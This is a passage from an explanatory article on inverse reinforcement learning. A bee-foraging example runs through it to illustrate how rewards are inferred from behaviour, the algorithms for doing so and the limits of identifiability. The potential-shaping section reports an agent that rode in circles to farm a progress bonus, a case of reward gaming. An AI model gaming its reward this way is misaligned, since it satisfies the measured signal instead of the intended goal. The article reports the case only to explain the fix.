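| D | 34 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The bee picks A. To fix the scale, give nectar, measured here as sugar, a weight of 1. The costs of a minute, a kilometre, a point of wind exposure and a point of risk are then t, d, w and p, all in milligrams of sugar. This choice assumes that the bee wants sugar, and it removes the all-zero solution. The value of patch A is 30 − 20t − 2d − 4w − p, and comparing it with the others gives three conditions:

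| Rejected patch | What the bee would have got instead of A | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | 10 mg less sugar, but 8 minutes, 1 km and 3 points of wind saved | 8t + d + 3w ≤ 10 |
| C | 6 mg more sugar for 6 more minutes, 1 km and 6 points of wind | 6t + d + 6w ≥ 6 |
| D | 4 mg more sugar for 4 more points of risk | p ≥ 1 |

Three very different bees meet all of these conditions. One minds only time, at t = 1.1. Another minds only distance, at d = 8, and another only wind, at w = 2. Each also has a risk weight of p = 2, and their other costs are zero. Their values for the four patches are as follows:

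| Bee | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds time | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Minds distance | 12 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Minds wind | 20 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

All three bees fly to A, so we can't tell them apart from a film of the trip. Because the conditions are linear, any weighted average of the three sets of costs also satisfies them. The trip is therefore optimal for a continuous range of bees that mind time, distance and wind in different proportions.

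The observed choice does not determine even the sign of the wind weight. A bee that gains 1 mg from each point of wind exposure, loses 12.5 mg per kilometre and has p = 2 would value A at 7, B and C at 6.5 and D at 3, so it would also choose A.

If a biologist had listed only sugar, time and risk, the conditions would put t between 1 and 1.25 mg per minute. This estimate looks precise only because leaving out distance and wind (d and w) amounts to assuming that the bee doesn't mind either. When the model includes them and all penalties are non-negative, t can be anywhere from 0 to 1.25 mg per minute.

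Unlike the other weights, the risk weight p has a lower bound but no upper bound. Patches A, B and C are equally dangerous, so comparing them doesn't constrain p. Only D differs in risk, and it is more dangerous. By rejecting D, the bee shows that it would give up at least 1 mg of sugar to avoid one chance in a thousand of being eaten. It may be willing to give up far more, since a bee with p = 1,000 would also choose A. To find an upper bound, we would need to see the bee turn down a safer patch. For example, if there were also a patch just like A but with no predators and only 25 mg of sugar, and the bee still flew to A, then p could be at most 5.

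Some choices would not be optimal under any weights. For example, a patch exactly halfway between A and B on every attribute would have 25 mg of sugar. Its value would be the average of A's and B's whatever the weights, so it could be optimal only if all three tied. If it had 24 mg instead, with the other attributes unchanged, its value would be the value of 1 mg of sugar below the average, and at least one of A and B would be better. A bee that chose it would refute the model, because either the bee isn't choosing optimally or it doesn't add up these five attributes with fixed weights and a positive weight on sugar.

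### Filming the same trip again

Scientists usually narrow an estimate by repeating a measurement. Here, a hundred films of the same bee flying to A, with the same patches on offer, give the same three inequalities a hundred times. The feasible set after the hundredth film is the one that the first film left. Repetition helps when each observation contains random error that averages out, but an observer who assumes an optimal bee has already treated the first choice as error-free. (If the bee sometimes errs, the frequencies of its choices do carry information.)

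A new rejected option can be just as uninformative. Suppose the bee ignores a new patch that is identical to D except that its risk is 7. The new inequality is 6p ≥ 4, so p must be at least 0.67, but the observer already knew that p was at least 1. Brown and Niekum's method deletes duplicate inequalities, then tests whether each remaining one is redundant by dropping it and checking whether the others still imply it.

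By contrast, a change in the bee's choice can be very informative. If the bee flies to B the next day under identical conditions, and is optimal on both days, the two patches must be equally good, so the inequality 8t + d + 3w ≤ 10 becomes an equation. This equation still doesn't identify the weights, because a bee that minds only time (t = 1.25), only distance (d = 10) or only wind (w ≈ 3.33) satisfies it along with the other conditions.

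A natural measure of ambiguity, the volume of the feasible set, is misleading when two patches tie. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, limiting the length of the weight vector so that the volume is finite. In the four-patch example, with non-negative costs, the rejection of B confines t, d and w to a region of volume 6.94, and the rejection of C cuts off a corner of volume 1, about a seventh of that region. But when A and B tie, the feasible region becomes a flat slice with zero volume, which implies no ambiguity even though bees with very different weights still fit the observed trip.

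Brown and Niekum found this flaw in an earlier algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes (2012), which picks the demonstrations that most shrink the volume and can stop too soon. They tested it on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight attributes. When it estimated the volume from 100,000 random points, it stopped after about five demonstrated choices on average, and a learner taught from these took a wrong action in 31 per cent of cells. With 10 million points, the figure was still 19 per cent. Brown and Niekum's algorithm does not use volume. It selects choices until they reproduce every non-redundant inequality of the full policy. It needed about 17 choices, and under 1 per cent of the learner's actions were wrong.

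### One trajectory and a whole policy

Those 17 choices were enough because the algorithm already had the optimal policy and could select the most informative states. Someone filming a bee can't choose the states and sees only those the bee passes through. In the model with 1,000 states and five actions, a trip that visits 20 different states yields at most 80 of the 4,000 inequalities.

Brown and Niekum illustrate the loss with a grid of six cells, five white and one grey. The expert wants to reach the top left corner, and the grey cell lies between it and the top right corner. From the top right, the expert takes the long way round through white cells. With γ = 0.9, this detour is worthwhile only if the penalty for entering the grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. The full policy implies exactly this limit and that white cells carry no positive reward.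 A demonstration from a different starting cell shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two penalties could be equal, and the expert would then have no reason to take the detour. A single demonstration from the top right would reveal as much as the whole policy.

For the bee, a similarly revealing start might be a moment when a gust rises halfway to patch A. Whether the bee continues or turns back shows something about how it weighs wind that a calm trip does not.

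When the observer sees only some states, it may be unclear what the bee gave up by not taking an action, because that depends on what it would have done next. The full policy specifies whether the bee would have fed or gone straight home after flying to a patch it never visits, but a single trajectory may not. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) handles this case by defining the set of rewards that make the observed actions optimal in a chosen subset of states, with the best possible behaviour everywhere else. This set is the union of the feasible sets of every policy that matches the filmed actions. Each feasible set is a cone, but their union need not be convex, so the average of two rewards that fit a trajectory may not fit it. The four-patch example avoids the problem because each option is a complete trip with known totals.

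Even a full policy reveals only the expert's top choice in each state. The bee's flight to A shows that A is at least as good as B, C and D, but not how the bee ranks those three. The bee that minds time prefers C to B, the one that minds wind prefers B to C, and the one that minds distance is indifferent. Larian and colleagues compared demonstrations with direct comparisons, in which a person states which of two trajectories is better. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible weights most, because in each one the expert passes over many alternatives at once. With unlimited feedback of a single kind, comparisons narrowed it further than demonstrations did, since they can also rank two options that the expert would never choose.

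## How do algorithms choose one reward among many?

An IRL algorithm has to return an answer even when the feasible set contains infinitely many rewards. Rawat and Rust describe the main algorithms as different principles for selecting one of these rewards. In the four-patch example, bees that mind time, distance or wind all fly to A, so an algorithm needs a further rule to choose among their rewards.

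### The widest margin

Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's choices win clearly. Their optimality condition gives one inequality for each rejected action in each state. Let M(s) be the smallest left-hand side among the inequalities for state s, which measures the expert's lead over the next-best action there. The algorithm then has to

maximise Σ M(s) − λ · Σ |R(s)|, with M(s) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state s.

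The condition M(s) ≥ 0 keeps the reward feasible. The limit R_max is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every lead, so without it the total could grow indefinitely. The λ term penalises large rewards and, according to The Gradient, encourages solutions in which only a few states have a nonzero reward. Linear programming solves such problems efficiently, even with thousands of states.

In the hive-and-flower problem, the expert's lead is R(flower) − R(hive) in both states. With R_max = 1, the programme gives the flower a reward of 1 and the hive −1 when λ is below 2. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the lead and both rewards are zero, which is the degenerate solution that the margin was meant to exclude. The bee's behaviour does not determine λ. In one of Ng and Russell's tests, only one state had a reward, and the estimated reward became simpler as they raised λ.

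The same rule also picks a winner in the four-patch example. Keep the weight of sugar at 1, rule out negative costs, and let the bee mind only one thing besides predators. The widest possible margins are then:

| The bee minds | Cost that gives the widest margin | Lead of A over the next-best patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1.14 mg per minute | 0.86 mg |
| Distance | 8 mg per kilometre | 2.00 mg |
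| Wind | 1.78 mg per point | 4.67 mg |

(The penalty for risk must be at least 2.17 mg in the last row, or D comes closer to A than B and C do.) No mixture of the three penalties beats wind alone. Patch C has six more points of wind than A, while B has only three fewer, so a penalty on wind can push C far down before B catches up with A. C's flight time is six minutes longer than A's and B's is eight minutes shorter, so with a penalty on time, B catches up before C has fallen far. Because of these differences between the patches, the rule selects a penalty on wind, and would do so even if the real bee minded only time.

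Small changes to the rule also change which reward it selects. The rule in lecture slides from Brown University (2024) adds up the leads of the expert's action over all the rejected actions, instead of counting only its lead over the next-best one. In the four-patch example, this raises the wind penalty to 3.33 mg per point, which makes A and B equally good.

Ng and Russell also gave a version for recorded trajectories, in which the reward is a weighted sum of attributes. It starts with random weights and a list containing one random policy. In each round, a linear programme finds the weights that maximise how much more reward the expert earns than the policies on the list. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under those weights, and this policy joins the list.

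Suppose the first rival is a bee that flies to C. A penalty of 5 mg per minute puts A 24 mg ahead of C, but it makes B the best patch, with a score of −40 mg compared with −70 mg for A. The algorithm therefore adds a bee that flies to B to the list of rivals, and the next weights have to put A ahead of both B and C.

This version replaces the strict optimality condition with a penalty, in case no weights make the expert optimal, and it limits the size of the weights. The limit makes the choice of units matter again. If the biologist records wind in tenths of a point, the same preference needs a weight only a tenth as large, so the limit restricts it less. The algorithm can then infer different preferences from the same film of the bee. Brown University's slides describe the original algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

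A more basic difficulty is that a margin exists only if one behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. If a bee flies to A one day and B the next, both choices can be optimal only if the two patches are equally rewarding, and then the margin between them is zero. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such cases are common, because experts make mistakes and models leave out things the expert responds to. Ratliff and colleagues had refined the margin rule in 2006 by requiring a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the expert's, but their method still looks for one reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores highest.

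### Matching the expert without finding its reward

For a robot designer, the choice among feasible rewards may not matter. Abbeel and Ng set out to match the expert's attribute totals instead, and the reason this works takes two lines. Write μ_E for the expert's totals and μ for the learner's. Under weights w, the two policies differ in value by

w·μ − w·μ_E = w·(μ − μ_E).

If the totals are equal, the difference in value is zero for every w. If the totals are within a distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the difference in value is at most ε. A learner that matches the expert's totals for sugar, minutes, kilometres, wind and risk therefore does as well as the expert under the expert's own weights, whatever they are.

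Their algorithm finds such a policy in these steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its attribute totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert leads all the policies found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the algorithm finishes, a designer can inspect the collected policies and pick a good one. Alternatively, the learner can draw one policy at random at the start of each episode, using probabilities that the algorithm chooses to bring the average totals within ε of the expert's.

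A simpler variant shows why the weights are a by-product. It keeps a mixture of the policies found so far, with totals μ̄, and sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄. If the mixture collects less sugar than the expert, sugar gets a positive weight in the next round. If it matches the expert on wind, wind gets a weight of zero, even if the expert hates wind. The weights describe the learner's remaining error, which depends on the policies it happened to try.

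Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and give a number of trajectories that is enough to estimate the expert's totals. With attributes scaled between 0 and 1, absolute weights that sum to at most 1, and m trajectories, it suffices that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of attributes and δ the accepted chance of failure. For five attributes, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5,300 trips, in a problem where values range from −10 to 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, and their experiments needed far less.

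In one experiment, an agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid, where 30 per cent of its moves went in a random direction. The grid had 64 square regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. The algorithm needed a few demonstrations to come close to the expert's score. A learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more.

In the other experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that tried to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced each style. In the careful style, the driver spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent, and both had almost no collisions.

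Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory guarantees nothing about them. Collisions had a negative weight for the careful driver and a positive one for the driver who aimed at other cars. But some weights have no basis in the demonstration. One driver stayed in the middle lane throughout and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81, the left lane −0.28, the right lane −0.51 and driving off either side of the road about −0.01. If these weights were the driver's preferences, the driver would rather leave the road than use the right lane, but the driver did neither in the demonstration.

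### An expert who makes mistakes

Both rules so far treat the expert's behaviour as a target to justify or match, and learn nothing from how often the expert departs from its best action. A soft-optimal expert chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/σ),

where Q(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and σ is the noise level. As σ approaches zero, the expert becomes optimal. As it grows, the choices become evenly random.

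The three bees that were indistinguishable as optimal foragers now behave differently. At a noise level of 1 mg of sugar, they visit the four patches in these proportions:

| Bee | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds time | 53.5% | 16.1% | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| Minds distance | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Minds wind | 96.2% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

All three bees still prefer A, but their mistakes differ. The bee that minds time chooses C 1.8 times as often as B, because C is worth 0.6 mg more to it and e^0.6 is about 1.8. The bee that minds distance chooses B and C equally often, and the bee that minds wind chooses B 7.4 times as often as C. Filming the same trip a hundred times would add no information about an optimal bee, but here it shows how the bee ranks the patches it usually rejects.

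Foragers that make fewer mistakes reveal less about their preferences. In a hundred trips, the bee that cares about time makes about 46 mistakes and the bee that cares about wind makes about four, so an observer would need far more footage to learn how the second bee ranks B and C.

Under this formula, the overall size of the weights also affects behaviour. Doubling every weight does not change an optimal bee's choices, but it makes a soft-optimal bee choose more consistently, exactly as halving the noise σ would. The data depend only on the weights divided by σ.

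### Why the exponential?

The exponential is one of many formulas that would favour better actions. Ziebart and colleagues derived it to address a weakness in Abbeel and Ng's criterion, that different behaviours can have the same attribute totals. Suppose patch E lies exactly halfway between patches A and B on every attribute. A bee that always visits E has the same average totals as one that alternates between A and B.

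They chose between such behaviours using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle selects the most evenly spread probability distribution that matches the observed totals, so it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match them. For A, B and E, this means visiting each a third of the time.

Formally, the method maximises the entropy −Σ P(i) log P(i) over all possible trips i, subject to the condition that the average attribute totals equal the observed ones. Each attribute's condition has its own multiplier w_k, and at the maximum the derivative for each trip must vanish:

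−log P(i) − 1 + w·f(i) + c = 0,

where f(i) lists the attribute totals of trip i and c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for P(i) gives

P(i) = exp(w·f(i)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all trips. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights, and the result is a soft-optimal expert with a noise level of 1.

However, the even spread is a convention that a real bee doesn't have to follow. If the bee always flew to E, the method would match its totals exactly but still predict the wrong patch two times out of three.

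Fitting the weights means making the observed trips as probable as possible. The logarithm of a trip's probability is w·f − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to a weight is the average total of that attribute under the model. The gradient is therefore

observed totals − expected totals.

If the model predicts more wind than the bees in the film encountered, the weight on wind has to fall.

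If a bee is filmed flying only to A and all five weights start at zero, the model gives each patch a quarter of the visits. The expected totals are 30 mg of sugar, 19.5 minutes, 2 km, 4.75 points of wind and a risk of 2. The observed totals are 30, 20, 2, 4 and 1, so the gradient is 0 for sugar, +0.5 for time, 0 for distance, −0.75 for wind and −1 for risk. After the first step, the model penalises wind and predators and slightly rewards long flights. Later steps adjust these weights but never converge, because doubling any weights that make A strictly best makes A even more probable, and so the estimates grow without limit. To converge, the method needs either some mistakes in the record or a penalty on large weights.

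When a fit reaches its maximum, the gradient is zero and the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. An extended abstract by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey adds that this holds even when the data can't determine the exact reward.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They described each route by 22 attributes, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.

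There are too many routes to add up exp(w·f) one route at a time. The general algorithm instead works backwards from the destination, computing the sum of exp(w·f) over all the ways to continue from each road segment. These sums give the probability of each turn. A second pass, forwards from the start, computes how often the model driver is expected to use each segment, which gives the expected total of each attribute. For the taxi data, the researchers saved further time by considering only reasonably good routes.

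They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested the predictions on the other 7,403:

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
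| Separate soft choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust summarise this as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but that figure is the average share of each route's length that the model predicted correctly. The model predicted at least 90 per cent of the route on only about half the trips. Its advantage over the alternatives was statistically significant, but it beat the closest one by only about one percentage point. So in an unchanged city, predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer one rule's weights to another's.

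The weights also give the rate at which drivers trade one attribute for another. The researchers expressed them in seconds of driving and found, for example, that each additional road segment was equivalent to 1.4 more seconds of driving, on top of the segment's other attributes. This favours routes with fewer, longer segments.

The third model in the table applies the soft-optimal formula at each junction, using the value of the best route from there. Ziebart and colleagues show its weakness with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Choosing evenly at each junction gives the separate route half the traffic and the other two a quarter each. On the way back, the junctions are in different places, so the proportions change. Maximum entropy gives each route a third in both directions because it compares whole routes. However, if a mapmaker draws one clover patch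 as two patches with identical attributes, maximum entropy predicts more bees there, even though nothing has changed for the bees.

The 2008 model also predicts poorly when outcomes are random. It weights an uncertain action by the average of exp(reward), which a few lucky outcomes can dominate. Leslie Real's bees preferred blue flowers with a steady 2 µl of nectar to yellow ones, a third of which held 6 µl and the rest nothing. With a reward of 1 per microlitre, the model gives blue a score of e² = 7.4 and yellow (e⁶ + 2)/3 = 135, so it predicts that 95 per cent of visits will go to yellow. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias and explain that Ziebart removed it in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices, not in the environment. With the same reward, this later version, maximum causal entropy, predicts an even split, but it still doesn't explain the bees' caution,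 which needs a different reward or a different account of learning. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### The economists' version

Economists had derived the same formula by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. In Rust's 1987 model, known as dynamic discrete choice, each action's reward has a second part that the agent knows and the observer doesn't. For example, a bee may choose C because of a lull in the wind that the camera didn't record.

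If these hidden parts are independent across actions and moments and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly those of the soft-optimal expert. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence with maximum-entropy IRL. With hidden rewards of mean zero and unit scale on one side, and a bonus of 1 per unit of entropy on the other, both models satisfy the same version of Bellman's equation:

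Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)).

The inner sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the logarithm replaces the maximum used in the ordinary equation. Two equally good options are together worth 0.69 more than either alone. In the economic reading, the extra value arises because the agent will see both hidden rewards before choosing and can take the better one.

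Since the equation has only one solution, the two models predict the same trajectories with the same probabilities, and they cannot be distinguished using any record of states and actions. In the first model, the bee has private reasons for flying to C, while in the second it gains something from varying its choices. Rawat and Rust prefer the first reading, because it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. But under that reading, the formula requires hidden rewards that are independent each time, and a gust can affect several patches at once and last for several trips.

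The equivalence is useful because economists have spent decades reducing the computation these estimates require. The direct approach solves Bellman's equation again for every set of weights it tries. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this by first estimating the choice probabilities from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of five attributes, a biologist then solves only six systems of linear equations, once each, before fitting the weights. The resulting estimate is less precise, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the weights.

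### A probability for every reward

All the methods above return a single set of weights, which hides how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept them all and gave each a probability. The observer starts with a prior, which says how plausible each reward is before any film. Multiplying it by the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices under that reward) and rescaling gives the posterior:

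P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R).

The likelihood uses the soft-optimal formula, where each action's value assumes that the expert will act optimally afterwards. Rawat and Rust interpret this as treating departures from the best action as optimisation errors.

Consider the three bees again, with equal priors, a noise level of 1 and ten filmed trips, all to A. The likelihood is the probability of choosing A, raised to the tenth power:

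| Bee | Likelihood of ten trips to A | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minds time | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Minds distance | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Minds wind | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The bee that minds wind is chosen for much the same reason as under the margin rule. Its weights put patch A ahead by 4 mg, so this bee would rarely err, which fits the ten perfect choices.

A single mistake overturns this result. If the bee goes to C on its eleventh trip, the posterior probability that it minds wind falls to 0.16 and the probability that it minds distance rises to 0.79, with 0.05 for time.

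However, these figures depend on the assumed noise. Multiplying all the weights of the bee that minds time by five, including its weight on sugar, leaves its exchange rates unchanged but makes it choose as if its noise level were 0.2. The likelihood of its ten trips to A then rises from 0.002 to 0.60, compared with 0.68 for the bee that minds wind. With a factor of six, it rises to 0.76, the highest of all. With a factor of five, its posterior after the eleventh trip, to C, is 0.74. The observer could therefore infer from the same eleven trips that the bee minds distance or that it minds time, depending on how consistent each bee is assumed to be, and ten identical choices reveal little about that consistency. A longer record would help, since frequent mistakes imply a high noise level relative to the weights.

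The prior matters most where the choices provide little information. No observed choice sets an upper limit on p, the weight on predation risk, so ten trips to A favour a bee with p = 1,000 over one with p = 2 by only 1.2 to 1 if both also dislike wind. Any stronger conclusion about p comes from the prior.

Other methods make similar assumptions implicitly. Rawat and Rust report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that Ng and Russell's margin method corresponds to choosing the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is sharply peaked at zero. Using the penalty λ therefore amounts to assuming that most states carry no reward. That assumption may suit a maze with one goal, but it is harder to defend for a meadow where every minute of flight reduces the total reward.

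With more than a handful of candidate rewards, the posterior has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of rewards in small random steps, accepting or rejecting each step so that it spends more time at more probable rewards. Each step requires the optimal values for a new reward, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this may mean solving the planning problem thousands of times. The paper's own algorithm, ValueWalk, moves through possible action values instead and computes the reward from them. This takes much less computation, because getting a reward from action values requires no planning.

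### Neural networks and adversaries

The classic maximum-entropy algorithm needs a list of all the states and a model of the transitions, so it can't handle a robot arm whose joints vary continuously. In 2016, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced guided cost learning, which represents the reward with a neural network and estimates the expected totals from sampled trajectories. It improves the policy only a little between reward updates, instead of solving the whole planning problem each time.

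In the same year, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon reformulated the matching of attribute totals as training two networks against each other. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner changes its policy until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. This needs no model of the transitions. But the discriminator's score depends on how often the expert visits each state, and therefore on the environment in which it was trained. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs.

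Justin Fu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They gave the discriminator a score with two separate parts,

g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

so that h can absorb any potential shaping and leave g as the reward. Retrained on this reward, the disabled ant learned to crawl. Their proof that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, requires an environment without randomness and a reward that depends only on the state. A bee in gusty wind, whose costs depend on where it decides to fly, satisfies neither condition.

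Recent work combines these networks with the economists' methods. Rawat and Rust single out GLADIUS (2025), by Kang and colleagues. It learns the value of each action and the expected value of the next state, then subtracts to obtain the reward. It needs no model of the transitions, and its error provably shrinks with more data and training if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true values. A 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray makes estimating discrete choice models up to a thousand times faster and allows neural-network rewards.

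More computing power has not removed the need for outside assumptions. GLADIUS requires the analyst to know the reward of one action in every state. Lee and colleagues (2026) used AIRL to study how people read serial fiction, with the text of the chapters as part of the state. To separate the pleasure of the current episode from the anticipation of later ones, they assumed that a reader who quits receives a reward of zero.

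## What stays ambiguous even with unlimited data?

A biologist who films a bee for longer gets a better estimate of how often it takes each action, but many rewards would fit even a perfect estimate equally well. To see which ones, suppose the biologist knows the bee's exact policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Suppose also that the reward can be any function of state and action. Restricting it to a few weighted attributes would rule out some of these rewards.

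A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind determine it uniquely, apart from stated harmless changes such as rescaling. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to the reward cannot be detected from any amount of data, for several kinds of data and several models of the expert. The list is short, but some of these changes would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve.

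### Scale and constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves an optimal bee's choices unchanged. A soft-optimal bee's choices depend on the ratio of its rewards to the noise level σ, so they stay the same only if σ is multiplied by the same number.

Measuring σ separately would make the scale of the reward identifiable. Nobody has done this for a bee, so researchers usually set σ to 1, which expresses every reward in units of the bee's noise. This makes comparisons between animals risky. If one bee's fitted rewards are twice as large as another's, it may want everything twice as much, or its choices may be half as noisy.

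Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, provided the bee's choices don't affect how long the episode lasts. Over an endless sequence of steps, it adds c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and over a fixed number of steps it also adds the same amount to each. If the bee's choices do affect the episode's length, a positive c favours policies that keep the bee out longer.

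Whether adding a constant to the reward changes the bee's choice between clover and heather depends on where the biologist decides that an episode ends. With γ = 0.7, the three-minute clover trip was worth 4.11 and the five-minute heather trip 3.60. If each trip is an episode, an extra reward of 1 per minute raises these values to 6.30 and 6.37, and the bee switches to the heather. If every episode instead lasts five minutes, with the bee waiting at the hive after a clover trip, both values rise by 2.77 and the bee still chooses the clover.

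### Potential shaping

The next change comes from attempts to make reinforcement learning faster. Engineers often add a bonus for progress towards the goal, which can backfire. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

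Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The rider now loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

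The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The bee can't change where it starts, so every policy's value from that state shifts by the same amount. Optimal policies therefore stay optimal and, as Klassen notes, nearly optimal ones stay nearly optimal.

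If the episode can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, or the last term would reward some endings over others. This is also why adding a constant c to every reward can change which behaviour is optimal in such tasks. Adding c is potential shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state, so the potential isn't zero in the final state.

Potential shaping can hide a real difference in motivation. Suppose one bee gets a reward for each microlitre of nectar it drinks, and another for each microlitre it unloads at the hive. Let each trip be one episode without discounting, and ignore the sugar burnt in flight. If the potential is minus the volume of nectar in the crop, shaping turns the first reward into the second, because the shaping bonus cancels the reward for drinking and adds an equal reward at unloading. The two bees behave identically on every trip that ends with an empty crop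 at the hive, so we can't tell from film of such trips whether a bee is rewarded for drinking or for unloading.

Predators can make it possible to distinguish the two rewards. A bee killed on the way home has drunk its nectar but never unloads it, so a bee that values delivery has more reason to avoid a dangerous return flight. Mathematically, death is a final state with potential zero, so the shaped reward would have to credit the bee for its load when it dies, which a reward for delivery doesn't do.

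Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of bonus guaranteed to leave optimal behaviour unchanged. In a single known environment, other changes to the reward may also leave the expert's behaviour unchanged, depending on whether the expert makes mistakes.

### One free number for every state

When a soft-optimal expert acts in a known environment and σ is fixed, the only remaining ambiguity in the reward is potential shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this for the version with an entropy bonus in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Kang points out that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had established the corresponding result for the economists' model in 2002.

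Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

R(s, a) = σ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

makes π exactly the policy of a soft-optimal expert, and every reward that does so has this form. The E stands for the average over the next state s′ after taking action a in state s.

The proof needs only the formulas for a soft-optimal expert. Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action and V(s) = σ · log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) the value of the state. The choice probability is then π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ). Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives

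σ · log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s),

and moving terms across gives the formula above with v = V. Any reward that explains the policy therefore has the required form.

For the other direction, suppose v is arbitrary and R is defined by the formula. If v is the value of each state, then Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)] = σ · log π(a | s) + v(s). Substituting this into the definition of V gives v(s) + σ · log Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value under this reward, and the choice probabilities are π.

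The hive-and-flower problem has two states, so two numbers are free. Suppose the bee, when at the hive, flies to the flower 80 per cent of the time and otherwise stays. At the flower it stays 90 per cent of the time and otherwise flies home. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, three choices of v give these rewards:

| Action | v = 0 in both states | v = 0 at the hive, 10 at the flower | v = 10 in both states |
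| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the flower | −0.22 | −9.22 | 0.78 |
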